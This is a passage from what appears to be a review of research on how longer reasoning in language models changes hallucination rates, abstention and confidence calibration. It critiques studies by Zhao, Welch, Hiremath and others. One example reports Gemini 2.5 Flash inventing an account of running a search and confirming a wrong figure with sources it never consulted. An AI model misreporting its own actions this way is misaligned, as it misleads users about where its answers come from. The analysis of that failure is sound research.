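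These percentages are partly arithmetic. Suppose a model declines 60 questions at low effort and gets only 5 right. New errors can come only from those 65 questions, so even if they were spread at random, 92% would fall on questions the model had declined. Two runs at the same setting would also differ on some questions, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The overall totals are more convincing. Every response is right, wrong or an abstention, so if wrong answers increase by 25 points while accuracy barely changes, abstentions must have fallen by about as much.

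One pair of Gemini 2.5 Flash responses shows how more reasoning can turn an abstention into an error. The question was about the amount of a defendant's bond in a 2006 Florida case. With 256 tokens, the model planned a search it couldn't run, reached the limit and replied "I don't know". With 512, it made up an account of running the search and "getting confirmation" from CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents. It answered $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000.

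On questions that need several steps, finishing the reasoning can help instead. One FRAMES question is who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year but ran out of room and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the FRAMES questions it got wrong with the smaller budget but not with the larger one, it answered 71.5% correctly with the larger budget.

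Using the extra computation for several separate traces had a more consistent effect. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 responses and took the most common one, the hallucination rate fell for all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy mostly stayed flat, because the vote usually replaced a wrong answer with an abstention. This is likely because wrong guesses differ between traces and split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer.

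### Where the wrong answer first appears

Zhao and colleagues also report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers appear earlier in the trace when it reasons for longer. On SimpleQA, its final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The answer also recurred more often in the longer traces, and Zhao and colleagues take both findings as support for confirmation bias.

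However, these positions are relative to the length of the trace, which grew more than eightfold on SimpleQA. If a trace grew from 100 to 800 tokens, a wrong answer that moved from 45.7% to 17.2% of the way through would move from about token 46 to about token 138. The wrong answer therefore appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. Any growth beyond a factor of 2.7 would put it at a later token. For FRAMES the equivalent factor is 2.6, and the traces there tripled between medium and high effort alone.

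This calculation is rough because it applies the growth in length across all questions to the wrong answers alone. The high-effort errors also include many questions that the model had declined at low effort. The share of the trace that comes after the answer's first mention rises from 54% to about 83%, but this doesn't show that the model settles on an answer sooner. We would expect the same rise if the model found a candidate and then kept re-checking it, and a longer trace has more room for repetition.

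### The information limit

To explain why accuracy levels off, Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that reasoning alone can't add information about a fact the model never learned. The proof applies to what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, where nothing in the question or in other facts points to the answer.

The proof uses mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *B* reduces one's uncertainty about *A*. It is zero when *B* gives no clue. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while reasoning, and *Y* its final answer. These form a chain:

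*A* → *M* → *T* → *Y*

Anything the model knows about *A* got there through training. Without a search tool, the trace depends only on the question, the model and random draws. Someone who already knew everything about the model would therefore learn nothing more about the right answer from reading the trace. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, says that information can't increase along such a chain:

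*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are *m* equally likely options, so that the initial uncertainty is log *m*, and let *e* be the probability that the final answer is wrong. Someone who sees the final answer could pin down the right one in two steps. They first need to know whether the final answer is right, a yes-or-no question that takes at most log 2 of information. If it is wrong, they need at most log *m* more to identify the right option. The uncertainty that remains after seeing *Y* is therefore at most log 2 + *e* log *m*. Since *I*(*A*; *Y*) is the initial uncertainty minus what remains, rearranging gives

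*e* ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) ÷ log *m*

For a birthday that the model has no information about, *I*(*A*; *M*) is 0 and *m* is 365. The bound is 1 − 0.693 ÷ 5.900, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. Blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time (364 in 365). The bound is lower because it uses log 2, the maximum possible uncertainty about whether a guess is right, even though a blind guess is almost always wrong.

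Here *e* counts an abstention as a failure to give the right answer. Separating abstentions out gives a lower limit on hallucinations:

hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) ÷ log *m*

A model that answers every such birthday question must hallucinate on at least 88% of them. If it answers half and declines the rest, the minimum is about 38% of all the questions, and blind guessing would produce hallucinations on just under 50%.

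The theorem's limit is the same for a short reasoning trace, a long one or none at all, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes hallucinations. A model that always says "I don't know" satisfies the limit without hallucinating. Zhao and colleagues say they observed the change in willingness to answer and did not derive it. The theorem also places no limit on mathematics, where the question determines the answer and the only difficulty is working it out.

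It also can't establish that missing information limited accuracy in their tests, because nobody measured *I*(*A*; *M*) for those questions. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it, even with reasoning on. Accuracy might therefore have stayed flat because extra reasoning is a poor way to retrieve the remaining stored facts, and a better method could still retrieve them.

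### Adding a search tool

A search tool gives a model information from outside it, which raises the limit on how many questions it can answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which are hard to answer without combining several documents. In one, the model has to name a 1980s animated film that is identified only through a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

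With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8%. The model answered only slightly more questions (61%, up from 57.8%), but the error rate among its answers fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not improve and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

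A larger budget also lets the model run more searches, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of thinking about the evidence from the benefit of finding more of it, and either explanation is consistent with the theorem.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found a similar divide in 23 models without any search tool. It tested how models respond to a group's answers to exam questions. On subjects where a model can work out the answer, reasoning before answering made models better at resisting the group and at accepting its help, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively. On subjects that depend on recall, the changes were +0.9 and −1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

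### Questions about things that don't exist

Asking about something that doesn't exist isolates a model's willingness to answer. Any answer is wrong, so the hallucination rate equals the answer rate. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token text collection, and asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.

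The two reasoning models tested, gpt-oss-20b and a version of DeepSeek-R1, rarely claimed that an invented thing existed when asked directly. When the question assumed that it existed, they usually made up more than ordinary chat models. But Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary chat model, did worse than either, giving a meaning for 87% of the invented terms. The test didn't include a matching non-reasoning version of either reasoning model, so differences in size and training data may explain the gap.

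A larger budget reduced the problem. These are gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rates:

| Question | Invented terms, low effort | Invented terms, medium effort | Invented names, low effort | Invented names, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% |
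| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 80.4% | 67.5% |

On SimpleQA, more reasoning effort made the same model hallucinate much more. One possible reason the studies' results differ is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to check whether the thing exists, which it does well. That check doesn't help with a question about Mylopoulos, who is a real Fellow of the AAAI. The studies also compared different effort levels, low with high in one and low with medium in the other.

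The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Jung and Gonen counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often hit the token limit first. If the unfinished traces would have ended in invented answers, the true rate of invented answers at medium effort would be higher.

A model that abstains can still make false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false claims about related things.

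### Reasoning about a simulated world

Models also hallucinate when the prompt contains everything they need. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 839 questions about small grid-based worlds described in the prompt. A program runs each world, so the researchers know the right answer to every question. Some questions only require reading the description, while causal questions require predicting what will happen next, such as which tiles an agent can still cross as a room floods.

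The reasoning budget made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which hallucinated on 4.8% of the questions with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% with reasoning off to 8.1% at maximum effort. Nearly all of that increase came from causal questions, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%, with most of the rise already present at low effort (25%). Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that simulating future events gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate states, but they did not examine the traces to test this.

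Their second test, with 529 questions about long records of an AI agent's command-line work, suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily with its reasoning budget, from 79.2% to 86.2%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% with no reasoning to 96.6% at high effort. The hardest questions were those whose correct answer is "cannot determine". On these, GPT-5.5 scored 80.8% with no reasoning, about 77 to 79% at three of the other settings and 84.3% at high effort. The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention, but only about 105 questions had this answer, and the drop from no reasoning to medium effort amounts to four questions.

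### Questions with missing information

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out essential information. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, for example, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some like this, some with false premises and some that nobody can yet answer. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

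In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained less on unanswerable questions than the chat models they were trained from, by an average of 24%. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, trained from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also dropped in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models usually do best. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

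Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget by interrupting s1.1 at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With larger budgets, the model was more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it abstained about as often in one set of mathematics problems and less often in another. DeepSeek's model behaved similarly, while the results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

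The reasoning traces often contained doubt that was missing from the final answers. This doubt would be an unreliable sign that a model should abstain, because traces for answerable questions contain it too. When the researchers counted it as abstention, they recorded more abstentions on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which often writes "Wait". A system prompt describing when a model should abstain worked better, increasing abstention in both kinds of model without making them decline many more answerable questions.

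Other studies suggest that models detect missing information early. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often identified the missing information near the start, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. Their responses were two to four times as long as for well-defined questions, while models without reasoning training gave short replies and quickly identified the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their responses often don't state when it isn't.

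Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, estimate that models recognize missing information no later than about a quarter of the way through the trace. They compared reasoning models from six families with their chat versions, after warning all of them that information might be missing. The chat models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. The evidence that missing information made traces longer was weaker than in the earlier work, with an 85% probability that the difference in length was real.

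They also tested people on 24 of the questions. The 83 participants in the analysis took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and abstained more reliably than the models. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they chose between two buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to say without prompting that a question couldn't be answered.

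Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a reward for correct outcomes and a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether the question was missing information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, traces became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, and about 60% of them were unanswerable, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other kinds of question. The penalty concerns information missing from the question, which can be identified by careful reading and is therefore easier to detect than a gap in the model's own knowledge.

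### Models released in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines the hallucination rate differently in its closed-book test of specialist knowledge. It divides wrong answers by all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50% by this definition and 20% by Zhao and colleagues'.

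The autumn results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) show how much more readily some models answer than others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, had a hallucination rate of 11% and the best net score, 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies it was wrong on about 22%.

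Reasoning effort made little difference near the top of the range. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% one level below the maximum. On the April version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 scored 57% at extra-high effort and 56% at high. In September, Artificial Analysis reported net scores of 43 and 44 for GPT-6 Astra at the same two levels. These comparisons cover only neighbouring settings, so they don't rule out the larger changes that Zhao and colleagues found between low and high effort.

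Differences between models at the same setting are much larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% at maximum effort, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% at the same setting with no loss of accuracy, so a model can reason at length and still abstain much more often.

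Anthropic reports that its newer Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

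## Why confidence rises when accuracy does not

When a model answers instead of saying "I don't know", many users have little besides its confidence to judge the answer by. Of the three measures of confidence, reasoning makes answer-token likelihood a worse guide to correctness and usually makes agreement between separate traces a better one. Stated confidence becomes a better guide in some studies and a worse one in others, and researchers only partly understand why.

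### Likelihood after the trace reaches a conclusion

Welch and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning. The researchers tracked the probability of "3 inches" at each token of the reasoning trace. It rose sharply as the trace converged on that answer and ended higher than it was without reasoning. By then, the probability mostly measured whether the answer would match the trace, an effect called implicit answer conditioning.

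To see how much this matters in practice, they measured how well each confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a system rejects its least confident answers first. If the score is useful, the error rate among the remaining answers falls quickly. The prediction rejection ratio compares this improvement with the best possible one:

prediction rejection ratio = improvement over random rejection ÷ improvement from a perfect ranking over random rejection

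A ratio of 1 means that the system rejects every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 means that the score is no better than chance. These are the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with a prompt to reason step by step, and in a version trained to reason:

| | Likelihood: none | Likelihood: prompted | Likelihood: trained | Agreement: none | Agreement: prompted | Agreement: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
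| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On all four datasets, the likelihood a model assigns to its answers is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the model uses reasoning, even where accuracy improves. On MathVista, the version trained to reason got 80.3% of questions right, compared with 63.6% for the version without reasoning, but the likelihood of its answers gave almost no indication of which ones were right.

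On the same set, the probability of the final answer rose through the trace at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but a probability can't exceed 1, so right and wrong answers can end up with similar scores near that limit. The rise also depends on factors that have little to do with correctness, such as how often the trace mentions the answer. On OK-VQA, answers mentioned more often tended to have a higher likelihood, even when they were wrong.

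Welch and colleagues tested the effect of these mentions by replacing every exact occurrence of the model's answer in the trace with a placeholder, then recalculating the probability of that same answer. In 3,900 OK-VQA cases where the trace contained the answer, this raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, almost the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

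On MathVista, the same edit raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A calculation can determine an answer without stating it, so much of the conditioning remains when the answer is hidden. The edit may also have damaged the calculation, since hiding random tokens lowered the ratio to −0.032.

The inflation depends on how strongly the text points to one answer, not on trace length. Longer traces went with lower likelihood, even when the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. In a further test on 200 MathVista questions, they had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, with all its earlier answers visible. After a single round, the probability of its next answer approached 1, but its accuracy didn't improve.

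### Agreement between separate traces

Welch and colleagues recommend using agreement between samples instead of likelihood, because a model that starts again can't condition on its earlier trace. They had results with and without reasoning for 16 combinations of model and question set. Reasoning reduced the calibration error of agreement across ten samples in all 16, and increased the calibration error of likelihood in 13.

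Generating the extra traces in parallel limits the delay but not the total compute. Fewer than ten samples still give a usable, though less accurate, score.

Oxford Pets is the one exception in the table. Reasoning roughly halved the ratio for agreement on this dataset, and the ratio also fell for the other three models that the researchers prompted to reason. Naming a breed depends on recognizing it, which reasoning does little to improve, so ten traces may repeat the same mistaken identification.

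Agreement can also be far higher than accuracy even when it ranks answers well. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned on MMMU-Pro-Vision, its majority answer was right 48% of the time, but its calibration error of 0.336 implies that agreement averaged about 82%. In the extreme case, a model repeats the same mistake nearly every time, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the questions about internet standards.

### Stated confidence at higher effort

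Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet token budgets of similar size. They conclude that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but their results vary by task. Averaged over both models and all five question sets, more effort improved calibration.

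On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps, neither changed much.

Changes in accuracy can produce this pattern by themselves. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 40 points if it is right half the time and 30 points if it is right 60% of the time. It looks better calibrated in the second case but is no better at judging its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came close to this, as its calibration error across the five sets fell almost exactly as much as its accuracy rose.

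The models' average confidence may even have risen on GPQA. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points, but calibration error fell by only 5.5. If the models were overconfident at every level, the error would have fallen by the full 10.8 points had their confidence stayed the same, so average confidence must have risen by about five points.

The clearest evidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning therefore raised both models' confidence in wrong answers, though only slightly for Claude. Confidence in right answers may have risen as well, in which case confidence could still help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

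Mei and colleagues also tried having a model review the trace in a new session. In one case, a model was asked when Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. When prompted in the second session to find flaws in the trace, the model noted that the answer rested on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%.

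Critical reviews like this improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened it for Claude. Claude had answered one chemistry question wrongly with 90% confidence, and three differently worded reviews each raised its confidence to 95%.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret. All the models answered fewer than 40% of SimpleQA questions correctly and were mostly overconfident, so almost anything that lowers their confidence will improve calibration there. On StrategyQA, where they were right much more often, the most critical prompt slightly increased calibration error. The reviews may have lowered confidence in general without detecting which answers were wrong.

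### Guessing how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that giving Gemini 2.5 Flash larger thinking-token budgets consistently worsened its calibration and increased its overconfidence.

"Calibration" has an unusual meaning here, however. The researchers took sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the label and asked the model to guess it. A model that guesses "very high" when the experts wrote "medium" overestimates the evidence for a scientific claim, but it may still be very unsure of its guess. The test didn't measure that uncertainty. The result therefore shows that longer reasoning led Gemini to treat scientific claims as better established than experts do, but not that it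 made Gemini too sure of its own answers.

At its best reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 45% of the labels correctly, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without reasoning. With web search, 2.5 Flash identified 88.3% correctly. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than the amount of reasoning. But the published reports print the label directly after each sentence, so a search that found the sentence could also have found its label.

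### Two models with opposite results

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reaches the most favourable conclusion. It compares six reasoning models with their chat versions on six question sets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the paper gives identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on every set, so one model's figures are probably a mistake.

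Researchers also interrupted traces to see how confidence developed. In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would have correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. In the reasoning models, calibration gradually improved over the trace. This shows that the later parts of a normal trace are useful, but it is weak evidence of what happens if a larger budget makes the trace longer.

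Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested one of the same pairs of models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B. On factual questions, they found the opposite:

| Question set | Study | Accuracy, chat → reasoning | Calibration error, chat → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
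| FreshQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Zeng and colleagues | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 |
| AIME (mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 |

On science and mathematics, the reasoning model is much more accurate and much better calibrated. On the four factual sets, the two models are about equally accurate, so something other than accuracy must explain why calibration improves on two sets and worsens on the other two.

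Differences in abstention explain part of the gap in calibration error. Zeng and colleagues excluded declined questions from their calibration figures for factual benchmarks. On FreshQA and SimpleQA together, the chat model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model only 76, so the chat model avoided many questions on which it might have been overconfident. On the questions that both models attempted, they were almost equally accurate (17.4% and 17.5%), but the reasoning model still had a higher calibration error (0.640 versus 0.591).

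The difficulty of the questions could also affect calibration. The reasoning model was better calibrated on the two easier factual sets and worse on the two harder ones. A trace about a familiar subject may contain real evidence for or against an answer, while a trace about an obscure one may contain mostly guesses.

The researchers also asked for confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues told the models to reason about how sure they were before choosing one of ten grades. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skipped this step, they made it continue. Zeng and colleagues just asked for a percentage after the reasoning.

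This may have affected the model's stated confidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so the reasoning model's average on NonambigQA was at most 69%. On FreshQA the limit was 85%, and the true average was probably close to that because the calibration error was so large. The model therefore stated much higher confidence on FreshQA, where it was right less often.

But both groups' results held up when they asked in other ways. Yoon and colleagues used different confidence scales and prompts. Zeng and colleagues asked for a probability instead of a percentage and, separately, asked the model to assess its answer in a second message. Each time, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was worse calibrated than the chat model on both factual sets. Testing one prompt on all four sets would help settle the question.

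Other results also suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the type of question. In addition to measuring likelihood and agreement, Welch and colleagues asked models whether their answers were correct and used the probability of "yes" as a measure of confidence. Prompting four models to reason reduced the calibration error of this measure on mathematics and expert-level questions, but increased it on OK-VQA, which depends more on general knowledge. Both results held for all four models. Accuracy on OK-VQA also fell, which accounts for most of the increase in calibration error for three of the models.

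Larger models may avoid this problem on factual questions. On SimpleQA, Zeng and colleagues measured a lower calibration error for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (0.324) than for the chat model DeepSeek-V3 (0.515).

### Longer traces and lower confidence

Zeng and colleagues also compared longer and shorter traces on science questions. Longer traces were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens, then worsened somewhat in the smaller models.

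Long traces can go with low confidence overall even if a larger reasoning budget raises confidence on every question, because question difficulty can distort comparisons of confidence just as it distorts comparisons of accuracy. This pattern is therefore compatible with the finding that more effort makes models surer of wrong answers.

### Estimates with a margin of error

Models can also express confidence as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models had to give a range with each estimate that was 95% likely to contain the true value. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and six others, most of them at three effort levels.

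The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but not significantly more likely to contain the true value. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Two models without reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest, so reasoning did not cause the overconfidence here.

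The comparison between effort levels is imperfect because models didn't always answer the same questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions, mostly because it reached its token limit while reasoning.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a technique called conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers. For each of these, they divided the model's error by the width of its range, then chose a multiplier *q* large enough to cover about 95% of the results. They applied it to new estimates:

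corrected range = estimate ± *q* × original width

If a model estimates 30% with a range of 27% to 33%, a multiplier of 2 widens the range to 18% to 42%. Widening the ranges this way brought most of the results close to the intended 95%. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, which makes a range four to ten times as wide by this formula, although the paper describes the expansion as two to five times. The correction needs at least 15 known answers for each combination of model, effort level and subject, and the corrected ranges may be too wide to be useful.

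In a small additional test, web search made the estimates worse overall. This differs from the climate test, perhaps because the statistics came from raw survey data and didn't appear in published sources. A search could find related figures but not the answer.

### Questions with many solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that long reasoning reduces overconfidence when a model must list every solution to a problem. They used two kinds of task, building timetables without conflicts and finding every group of numbers that adds up to a given total. They compared a model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of all correct solutions it found.

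With short reasoning, chat models found few of the solutions but were highly confident, and their calibration error on the timetables exceeded 78 percentage points in all three model families. The error was at least 18 points lower for reasoning models. Reasoning models became less confident on problems with more solutions, while the chat models' confidence stayed high.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning models after different numbers of reflections. As reflections increased, recall rose and confidence fell. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of long and short traces on different problems. The pattern differs from that on factual questions, perhaps partly because a model searching for further solutions often finds some, which shows that its earlier list was incomplete. Re-checking a half-remembered date provides no such evidence.

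Recall is a demanding standard for judging confidence, however. On the number problems, 86% of the solutions listed by Qwen3-8B with long reasoning were correct, but these correct solutions made up only 21% of all the solutions. High confidence would be reasonable if the model was rating whether its listed solutions were correct, but badly wrong if it was rating whether the list was complete.

Using separate traces also helped here. Guan and colleagues combined the answers from 32 traces and weighted confidence by how often each answer appeared. Qwen3-8B's recall rose from 10% to 50% on the timetables and from 21% to 51% on the number problems. Calibration error fell from 77% to 64% on the timetables and from 68% to 65% on the number problems, so the combined answers were still very overconfident.

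### The hypothesis lock-in model

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose hypothesis lock-in as a mathematical explanation for overconfidence. They treat premature confidence as a general rule. In their account, the model first forms a guess from the question. It then writes a trace, conditioned on that guess, that increasingly supports it. Finally, it states a confidence that depends on how consistently the trace supports the guess.

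The central assumption is that the model never revises its first guess, so extra reasoning can't change its accuracy. If ε is the probability that the first guess is wrong, and *p*(*B*) is the average confidence at reasoning budget *B*, then

overconfidence gap = *p*(*B*) − (1 − ε)

Suppose a model's first guess is wrong 40% of the time and further reasoning never changes that guess. Accuracy then stays at 60% no matter how long the model reasons. If the extra reasoning raises average confidence from 60% to 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 30 percentage points.

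Hiremath and Hiremath's conclusion follows from their lock-in model, which assumes that a language model does not revise its guesses, but they acknowledge that real models do. The assumption also conflicts with the pattern they set out to explain, in which calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse. They attribute the early improvement to corrected mistakes, which the lock-in model rules out.

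One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, with prompts that asked for no, light, medium or heavy reasoning. It tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence. If the models gave unusable responses more often when they were unsure, the remaining responses would make them look too confident.

A more serious problem is that the paper's main figures contradict each other:

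| Model and reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| 8B, light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| 8B, medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| 8B, heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |
| 70B, none | 82.5% | 0.155 | 0.035 |

Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The gap is the weighted average of the differences in the individual bins, where overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Calibration error ignores the signs, so nothing cancels:

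Σ weight × |confidence − accuracy| ≥ |Σ weight × (confidence − accuracy)|

Every row of the table breaks this rule. Averaging the three runs at each setting doesn't explain this, because the rule should hold for each run and therefore for their average.

The calibration errors are more likely to be wrong than the gaps, because the paper's average confidence of about 0.984 for heavy reasoning matches the accuracy and the gap in that row. If the gaps are right, the smaller model was most overconfident without reasoning, and heavy reasoning halved the gap, which is the opposite of what the lock-in model predicts. Its accuracy rose by 28 points, while its average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

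Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule for deciding when to stop reasoning, called CABStop. At regular intervals, the system asks the model for its answer and confidence. It then estimates accuracy separately, for example by generating five continuations of the trace and counting how many agree with the current answer. Reasoning stops when

stated confidence − estimated accuracy > δ

The suggested tolerance δ is 0.1. If the model is 95% confident but only three of the five continuations agree, the difference of 0.35 exceeds δ, so reasoning stops.

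The researchers have not tested the rule, and they point out that it fails when all the continuations repeat the same wrong answer. Estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the rule detects no overconfidence. This failure is especially likely because the continuations start from the same unfinished trace, so any conclusion already in it will influence all of them. Welch and colleagues used separate traces, which avoid this shared influence.

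Stopping also doesn't correct the confidence, because the system still reports the number that the rule flagged as too high. It could report the level of agreement instead. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was widest before it had reasoned at all, so a rule that measured the gap correctly might have stopped it at the first check, before it reached many of the right answers that heavy reasoning produced.

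## Testing whether reasoning drifts towards the starting belief

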